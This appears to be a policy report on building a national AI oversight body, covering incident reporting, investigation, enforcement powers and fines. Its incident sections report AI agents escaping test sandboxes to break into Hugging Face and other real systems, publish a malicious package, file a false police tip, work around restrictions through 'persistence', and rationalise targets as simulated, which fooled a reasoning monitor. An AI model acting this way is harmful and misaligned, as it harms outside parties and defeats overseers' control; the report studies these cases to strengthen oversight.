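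Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation could continue. Two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and made it public on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the breach on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July. Its staff had noticed important signs weeks before the breach, but they failed to understand the signs in May and were wrong to let the evaluation continue in June.

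OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about. In one case Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

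The Anthropic incidents were mainly a failure to notice. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to stop it.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police did no known damage, but it took almost as long to discover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on the police department's site for unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description" near the scene. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator spent time on it.

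Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms in general. No one had decided beforehand whether the model was allowed to send a tip, and no one noticed at the time that it had. The anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues recommend is weak here because it depends on people making such decisions in advance.

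Anthropic attributed most such cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). In another case, Mythos 5 took data from a state agency's website without paying the required fee, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with sites run by the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

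In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping their test environments, and that other developers' silence did not mean their models had never done so. Within weeks, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into a real system during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

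### Months to notice, days to tell

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time before the developer knew | Time from then until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in hacking tests, from April | Anthropic, searching old records | About three months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Claude in a hacking test, January | Anthropic, in a later search | About seven months | Less than six weeks |
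| False tip in Philadelphia | Anthropic, searching old records | 72 days | 9 days |
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | About ten days | About a day |

Most reporting laws set a deadline that runs from when the company discovers an incident. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 of those and told them within nine days of finding out. A 72-hour deadline would therefore have shortened the wait by only six days, and a 15-day deadline would not have shortened it at all. Counting from discovery also favours companies that don't look very hard for incidents.

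The body should therefore require developers to search their agents' records regularly and to report how long each incident went unnoticed. Large searches are practical. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This process turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

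But software can make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident with the malicious package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A body that relied on such searches would need to repeat some of them with different methods.

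### What counts as an incident

California's law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to KQED, the Hugging Face breach did not count as one because it killed or injured nobody, caused no catastrophic harm and began in a safety evaluation. The law's author, Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the breach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

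Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which also would not have covered the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and only systems that their operators offer to others. The breach began in a structured test, and the main model involved was for internal use only.

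The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, defines incidents more broadly. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists loss of control as an incident whether or not it harms anyone. An agent that escapes its test environment would probably qualify, though the bill would be clearer if it specified this. The framework that Anthropic proposed in June would count loss of control only if it killed or injured someone, so Anthropic's own four incidents would probably not have qualified.

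| Rule or proposal | Deadline | What developers must report | Hugging Face breach covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm from AI, and some deception by models | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same as in California | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Unclear |
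| FRONTIER Act, a bill | 72 hours | Loss of control, theft of a model, catastrophic harm, some deception | Probably |
| Anthropic's framework, a proposal | 15 days | Loss of control that kills or injures, theft of a model, catastrophic harm, some deception | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | 15 days | Incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to others | No |

There is a sensible reason to exempt tests from reporting, which is that developers run them to provoke bad behaviour and might test less if they had to report every bad result to the government. But the exemption should depend on where the effects stop, not on where the event began. A model that writes harmful code inside a sealed test environment gives the testers useful information. If the model reaches somebody else's server, the developer should have to report it, because the server's owner is affected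 whether or not it happened during a test.

A body could define an incident as any case in which an AI system acts on people or computers outside the limits its operator set, or keeps running after an order to stop. In a near miss, the system would get past one safeguard, and only another safeguard, or luck, would prevent harm. Under these definitions, the false tip is a minor incident, and what OpenAI's team saw in late May is a near miss.

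Deadlines matter much more once near misses must be reported. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June. With a 72-hour deadline, the body would have heard by 30 June, more than a week before the agents began targeting Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline, it might not have heard until 12 July, when the agents were already inside.

### Compulsory and confidential reports

Compulsory reporting suits serious incidents, because companies have reasons to keep those quiet. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's complaint alleges that the company had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators about more than 80 (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested this allegation, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a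 problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The White House has moved towards a general duty. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that officials announced on 9 October that AI companies must notify the parties affected by incidents involving their models. This helps the victims but does little for other developers whose models may have the same fault.

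A confidential channel for individuals would pick up smaller events, as well as what staff saw and thought during large ones. The person on call on 27 June knows what the alert looked like, how many other alerts came in that night and whether stopping the run seemed worth the trouble. A company's lawyers are unlikely to put that in a formal report, and the employee won't volunteer it if they are likely to be fired for it.

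The body could also pass warnings on quickly, which United could not do in 1974. Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found its first three incidents in two days. If other developers had received OpenAI's late-May observations, with the company's name removed, Anthropic might have found its April incident about eight weeks earlier and closed the connection.

Having two channels would also help the body estimate how much it never hears about. If companies report *a* events, individuals report *b*, and *m* events appear in both sets, the total is roughly

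*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose companies report 40 events and staff report 15, with 10 events reported by both. The estimated total is 60. Together they have reported 45 different events, so about 15 remain unreported. This estimate works only if the two channels are independent. The most conspicuous events probably reach both, in which case the true total is higher than 60.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, control or repair aircraft in the United States, but there are around five frontier developers, so a few technical details could identify the company and even the team. An AI scheme would have to rely more on legal protection for the person who reports. An organisation with no power to punish anyone could take NASA's role and pass on only what other developers need to know.

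The leniency should cover honest mistakes by individuals. It should not shield the company from liability to the people it harmed or excuse it from filing its own compulsory report. More than a hundred Cruise employees knew, when officials did not, that the taxi had dragged a pedestrian. A confidential reporting line might have given the regulator another way to find out.

The body could also receive too many reports. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort through incident information as one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk. NASA's analysts read every report but examine only some in depth. An AI body could do the same, starting with cases where several safeguards failed at once or the same fault appeared at two companies.

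### Protecting people who speak up

Some employees will need protection from their employer as well as from the regulator. California's law bans retaliation against certain staff who report a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The law's specific protections are for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Contractors are not covered, and an engineer who maintains the company's network and notices agents using it to talk to one another may not be either.

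The EU's rules are broader. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason.

Federal law in the United States has no equivalent for AI. A House committee has had the AI Whistleblower Protection Act since May 2025 but has not yet taken it up for amendment and a vote. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act had a section on whistleblowers, but its sponsors left it out. As introduced, the bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially to the government, so an employee could use the channel but might lose their job for doing so.

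Anthropic's framework would also protect contractors and ban contracts that stop people from reporting. The ban matters because OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their vested shares at stake. OpenAI dropped the condition after this became public in 2024.

Developers reasonably worry that an employee may misunderstand a technical problem or reveal a trade secret. Both worries are weaker when the employee goes to a public body that must keep the information confidential than when they go to a newspaper. Protection should therefore apply to anyone who reports to the body in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

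### An accident investigator for AI

Nobody has the NTSB's role for AI, and outside investigators work by invitation. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the model behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. METR has also signed an agreement with Anthropic to examine the company's four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to records and lets staff share confidential information, but it runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if Anthropic agrees. These terms are generous, but a company can refuse to offer them. Members of Congress complained in a follow-up letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that Anthropic had not given them information they had requested, and asked whether the company would publish METR's findings in full.

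Prosecutors can compel answers. In August, for example, Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena over the breach, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But a prosecutor looks for violations, and a company facing penalties will have its lawyers review every sentence. Such an investigation may be the right way to deal with misconduct, but it is a poor way to find out why a tired employee let a run continue.

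An independent investigator matters because a company's first explanation may be wrong, even when the company is trying to be open. In July Anthropic said its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped when it realised its target was real.

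Anthropic then restarted the models from chosen points in the records, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the situation was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The newest model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In September Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

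AI investigators can come close to rerunning an incident if the developer still has the model and the full record, whereas aircraft investigators can't make the same crew fly the same flight again. The law should therefore require a developer to preserve the model, the full record, the alerts and staff messages about them as soon as it suspects an incident.

In 2024 Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create the mandatory part. As introduced, it includes no subpoena power to investigate the reports, and it requires them to contain little more than the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

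The United States briefly had something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 on the model of the NTSB, published a frank report in 2024 on how Microsoft's failures had let hackers into officials' email. It had no subpoena power and no statute of its own, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another major intrusion.

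An AI investigator could be small, perhaps with a staff of a few dozen that borrows specialists for some cases. It would need the power to demand records, copy models' logs and interview staff, but not to fine anyone. The national body and the developers should have to answer its recommendations publicly within 30 days, instead of the 90 that the transportation secretary gets to answer the NTSB's. The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report of the facts within about a month and takes one to two years to finish the final one. For AI, the preliminary report would matter more, because other developers may be running the same kind of test that week.

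## What should the body be able to order when control falls short?

An accident investigator can explain a failure but can't make anyone fix it, so the national body also needs the power to give orders. American proposals range from OpenAI's June blueprint, under which a federal agency would test but not block frontier models, to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI. Most of the argument is about whether officials should be able to stop a release. The record of bank supervisors and medicines regulators suggests that what the body can order short of a halt, and what makes it act in time, matter just as much.

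### Seven powers

| Power | What the body might do to an AI developer | Use by another regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Report that staff failed four of ten stop drills | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's colour ratings |
| Recommend | Advise the company to let night staff stop a job without permission | The National Transportation Safety Board's advice after crashes |
| Require a fix | Order that change by a set date | The Federal Aviation Administration's repair orders for aircraft |
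| Fine | Charge for each day the change is late | The $1.5 million that Cruise paid the US road safety agency |
| Restrict | Cap the number of agents, or what they can access | The Federal Reserve's cap on the size of Wells Fargo |
| Halt | Stop all use of a model | California's suspension of Cruise |
| Refuse approval | Keep a new model out of use until the developer shows it can control it | The Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines |

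The body should be able to skip steps in urgent cases. It can respond to a missing log by ordering the company to supply it, but if an agent is attacking somebody's servers, it should be able to order a halt that takes effect within minutes.

A restriction often suits a failure of human control best, because companies lose control partly by running too many agents with too few supervisors. Suppose a company's reviewers can check *R* actions a day, spot a share *d* of the harmful ones among them and stop a share *s* of those in time. If the body wants them to catch at least a share *c* of all harmful actions, the company may run at most

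*N* = *R* × *d* × *s* / *c*

actions a day. With 5,000 reviews a day, *d* at 0.9, *s* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.6, the cap is 6,000 actions. The company can raise the cap by hiring reviewers, improving its monitoring or stopping agents faster, and officials don't have to choose for it.

After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve took a similar step in 2018, barring the bank from growing until it improved its governance. Customers kept their accounts and the bank had a strong reason to improve, though it didn't satisfy the Fed until 2025.

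Restrictions work better if companies know them in advance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories. The levels would cover loss of control, among other hazards.

The body also needs powers over organisations that use AI. If a bank's staff can't stop its AI agent in time, the order should go to the bank, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

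### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can have the powers they need and not use them. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. On 9 March 2023, frightened depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

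According to the Federal Reserve's review, supervisors gave the bank six formal findings in November 2021 on how it prepared for withdrawals. Examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. In August 2022 they began drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing problems, but they had not finished it when the bank failed.

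After breaching its own interest-rate limit in April 2022, the bank got back within it by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there. An AI developer could similarly avoid having to act by raising the threshold at which its safety rules require action.

Supervisors told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. The review blamed a shift in policy after 2018. Michael Barr, who wrote it, favoured tougher supervision and so had a reason to reach that conclusion, but the Government Accountability Office separately found that regulators had not escalated in time.

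An AI body could impose a restriction automatically when a serious finding is still open after, say, 30 days, unless a named official publishes reasons for waiting. But inspectors may record fewer serious findings if they know each one could trigger a restriction. Limiting the rule to measured results, such as failed stop drills, would help because an inspector can't easily leave those out. Barr's review also proposed that badly managed banks hold extra capital or liquidity until they improve. The AI body could similarly require a developer with an open finding to add reviewers or run fewer agents.

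### How the medicines gate works

Since 1962, American law has required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve new medicines before they are sold. The 1938 law worked more like OpenAI's plan: a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence of safety, and could start selling after 60 days if the agency had not objected.

In September 1960 a company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey had kept it off the American market. But the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for loosely regulated trials, and at least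 17 American children were born with defects.

Congress then required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new medicine, based on proper trials showing that it is safe and that it works. A company must now notify the agency before it first tests a new medicine on people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. After the trials, FDA reviewers examine the underlying data and aim to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application, or six months for a priority one. If they miss the target, the medicine stays off the market until they decide.

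Under OpenAI's blueprint, officials could not object to a release at all, which makes it weaker than even the 1938 law. Thalidomide also shows why checking a product only at the point of sale comes too late. A frontier model can do harm during training or internal use, so an AI body would need something like the FDA's power to stop a trial before it starts.

### What the gate gains and what delay costs

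Most medicines that enter human trials never reach approval, often because they turn out to be unsafe or ineffective. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in mid-stage trials. Larger trials failed to confirm the benefit of 21 of them and revealed safety problems with eight. These cases show that experts' early confidence can be wrong, but not how often, because the agency picked them to illustrate the problem.

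Delay also causes deaths. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new medicines reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 drug law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. The number fell in other countries too, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

A later reform gives better evidence about the effects of delay. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster, though medicines still needed approval before sale. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while medicines later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But the fees came with target dates for decisions, and Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that medicines approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety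 problems than others.

For AI, a delay is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* > *b* × *t*

where *p* is how much the delay reduces the chance of a disaster, *H* is the harm the disaster would do, *b* is the benefit lost each day and *t* is the length of the delay in days. If a new model would bring benefits of $100 million a day beyond those of the old one, a 60-day delay costs $6 billion. That could never be worthwhile to prevent $1 billion in damage, the threshold in several of the bills. It would be worthwhile to cut the chance of a $600 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. So the body should mostly use quick fixes and narrow restrictions, and keep long delays for the worst risks. The sum leaves out who bears the harm, which matters when the victims never agreed to use the model.

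The comparison with medicines is limited because the FDA reviews a fixed molecule for a stated use, whereas no trial could cover all of a frontier model's thousands of uses. An AI body could more realistically decide whether developers have shown that they can notice what their model does and stop it.

### Approving changes in advance

Unlike a medicine, software keeps changing after approval, so the FDA accepts "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices that contain AI. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. With its application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

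The research head's correspondence agent could have a plan like this. Its provider could install a new version if supervisors still caught 90% of planted faults and could stop the agent within a minute. The provider would need new approval before letting the agent write to journalists for the first time. A frontier developer could use a plan to add agents or update its monitors, but the plan should not cover a much stronger model, because nobody can specify beforehand what that model will be able to do.

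### The American proposals compared

OpenAI's blueprint would put some pressure on developers by requiring them to publish the evaluation's findings and their response, and by barring federal agencies from using a frontier model without a recognised evaluation. Losing government customers would hurt a company, but would not stop it from using a model internally. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes liability for severe harm as the backstop that would give the other duties consequences, yet the blueprint covers it in a single principle.

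Anthropic's June framework lists options for blocking unsafe models. An agency could act if a developer did not complete the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

By October the company had chosen a narrow version of this. Under its draft bill, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

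As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The thresholds of harm for that finding are the same as in Anthropic's draft. Short of that, the bill mostly requires written plans and reviews. After an auditor recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the auditor has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets no penalty for a developer that declines to make the fix, although later regulations could require some fixes.

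Under the bill, the government would probably have received a report on the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours and could have ordered a new assessment. But the breach hurt nobody, so the secretary might have had no ground to restrict OpenAI's agents. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly complains that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps early. The bill would leave officials recording faults until a catastrophe was close, which is the mistake to avoid after Silicon Valley Bank.

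The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Act covers a system only if training cost over $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would have no revenue from the previous year, so the most capable systems might not be covered at first.

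The SAFE AI Act would come closest to regulating human control itself. Its outline includes required levels of meaningful human oversight, limits on capability growth, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose what the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". Most of the measures would start only after 18 months. At the newest estimated rate, the tasks that AI can finish would become 32 times as long in that time. Any limit in the statute could be obsolete before it applied, so the body would need to be able to update it.

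Other proposals would require companies to get permission in advance. The MONITOR Act relies on licences. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, which Congress itself would grant to those worth $1 billion or more, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. A licence gives officials leverage over a company's whole business, which helps with a company that keeps breaking the rules but is poorly suited to a single badly supervised agent. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft from September combines a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models.

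In his November essay, Amodei went further than Anthropic's draft bill. He proposed that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. He also suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If a developer brought a new model into its research every 120 days and the full wait were added to that cycle, the pace would fall by 33% to 43%. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The wait would also give examiners time, although METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is longer than 60 days.

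| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | None | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency or a court, as options | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant catastrophic risk | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not introduced |
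| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee; a sponsor is revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A serious incident outside testing | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government, in an emergency | Serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
| Amodei's principles | Federal government | A model that testers judge unsafe | Essay |
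| Sanders and Casar's bills | The law itself, through a pause and a ban | Training compute, or superintelligence | In committee in both houses |

### Prospects in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, is revising it and may go ahead without the other, Jay Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan has published a summary but no bill text.

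The change on state laws matters because the original bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft that preceded this bill the best federal framework so far, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. If Congress removes state powers and gives the federal body few powers it can use before an emergency, developers could face less pressure than they do now.

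Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Democrats would therefore need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

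President Trump has shown little sign of accepting strong powers. His June order rejected compulsory licensing and cut the government's early access to new models from the 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Wiblin thinks incident reporting and kill switches might still win enough support to survive a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also identifies openings for bipartisan legislation, but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.

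### What a fine is worth

A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns about $137 million a day. The proposed fines look small beside that.

| Maximum daily fine | Share of the company's daily revenue |
|---|---|
| $1 million (FRONTIER Act, most violations) | 0.7% |
| $2 million (AI Kill Switch Act, most violations) | 1.5% |
| $10 million (FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order) | 7.3% |
| $20 million (AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order) | 14.6% |

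The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover would cost the same company $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A fine of $2 million a day would take more than two years to reach that sum.

Suppose the body halts a model that brings in a share *x* of the company's $137 million daily revenue, and the company keeps half of that share after running costs. Obeying the order then costs the company $137 million × *x* × 0.5 a day. Defying it is cheaper when *x* is above 29% if the fine is $20 million a day, or above about 15% if the fine is $10 million a day. A company's leading model could easily bring in a larger share than either.

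Few large companies would openly defy a government order just because the fine is small. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could issue an injunction, and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison. Small fines are a bigger problem for duties that seldom make the news. A company that kept an auditor from seeing embarrassing logs for 30 days would risk a $30 million fine, an amount it earns in little more than five hours.

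A flat fine can also be too large. The FRONTIER Act covers developers with revenue of just over $50 million in three years, or about $46,000 a day. A $1 million fine would be more than 20 times that daily revenue. Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with worldwide revenue and raise them for repeat violations. That is fairer, but it would be too lenient on a well-funded developer that sells little, so the body could base the fine on revenue or development spending, whichever is higher. Congress could also set a minimum, as in Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill for compulsory testing, where fines start at $1 million a day (LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)).

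### Guarding against misuse of the powers

An official who can halt a model can also use that power to punish a company or help its rival. This worry became concrete in June, when Anthropic's models were withdrawn under an order the government did not publish.

The FRONTIER Act limits the secretary's power to restrict a model. The secretary must give reasons for an order, tell Congress within three days and state what would end the order. A first, provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by finding that the danger still exists. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

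But except on constitutional claims, a judge could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the first order lapse, a company could lose its main product for 45 days without a judge considering whether the order was justified. By comparison, the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or so, while it stayed in force, would protect the company without leaving a dangerous model running.

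Anthropic's framework has a stricter safeguard: the agency could act only on listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk. This would prevent many arbitrary decisions, but it would also leave officials unable to act on a danger that the company's evaluator had missed. A reasonable compromise is to let the body act on its own tests if it has published the test and the pass mark beforehand. A developer that failed a drill because its staff took three hours to stop a model could dispute the timing, but it would struggle to show that the resulting order was arbitrary.

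### Foreign and open models

For most countries, every frontier model is foreign. A national body can bar a foreign model from its own market, as medicines regulators do with foreign drugs, and order local banks and hospitals to stop using it, but it can't stop an overseas developer from training the model or using it internally. These powers give countries with large markets some influence over developers abroad, and countries with small markets much less.

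Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. That is a serious argument against stopping all domestic developers for years, but it has less force against an order to fix a stop button. The best-known breaches of 2026 involved American developers' own models during tests, and foreign competition does not make those companies better able to stop their agents. An order to a developer also has no effect on a stolen copy of its model. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies, which is a reason to require better security before a company trains a stronger model.

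Open models are harder to deal with because the developer can't switch off downloaded copies, and an order would have to reach everyone who has one. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to people who knowingly help the developer violate the order. The order probably wouldn't cover someone who had downloaded the model independently.

The case for approval in advance is therefore strongest for open release, the one kind of release that no later order can undo. The FRONTIER Act would require only a public report. Requiring approval would have a downside, because open models let researchers examine how AI works and let small companies avoid depending on a few suppliers. A sensible rule would apply only to models above a capability threshold, and would let a developer offer the model through its own servers while officials decided.

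### The case for a ban

Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes the bills that Casar and Sanders have introduced. The bills would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

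Their argument shows a limit of every power in the first table. An order to halt works only if somebody can carry it out. If a system could resist being shut down, or copy itself to computers its developer did not control, the order would come too late and a fine on the developer would change nothing. A decision about such a system would therefore be effective only if it were made before anybody built the system.

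Amodei replies that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely if they slow down enough. The pause would also cover many systems that nobody would call superintelligent, because training compute is a crude guide to danger and the pause would start at a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A ban on superintelligence itself would still require a body that could test systems to decide which ones qualify.

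Amodei may be closer than he sounds to Casar and Sanders on what officials should do when a developer can't show that people could stop its model. He would let the government block the model and give the company another chance. Casar and Sanders would forbid the company from trying again once the work led towards superintelligence. Which approach is right depends largely on whether anyone can produce convincing evidence of control over a system more capable than its supervisors. Drills can show that a stop button works on today's models, but not that a much more capable model would let people use it. Until better tests exist, an honest regulator would have to refuse to approve such a model, which in practice would be a temporary ban.

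## What legal form, money and staff would keep the body independent and competent?

Refusing to approve a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so the developer will put pressure on whoever makes the decision. Officials can resist more easily if neither the company nor a politician friendly to it can dismiss them or cut their budget. They also need staff skilled enough to get the decision right. A country can choose between four main legal forms.

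| Form | Example | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in a ministry | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The government | Taxpayers |
| Independent commission | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Mostly the nuclear industry, through fees |
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Its member firms and its own board | Its member firms |
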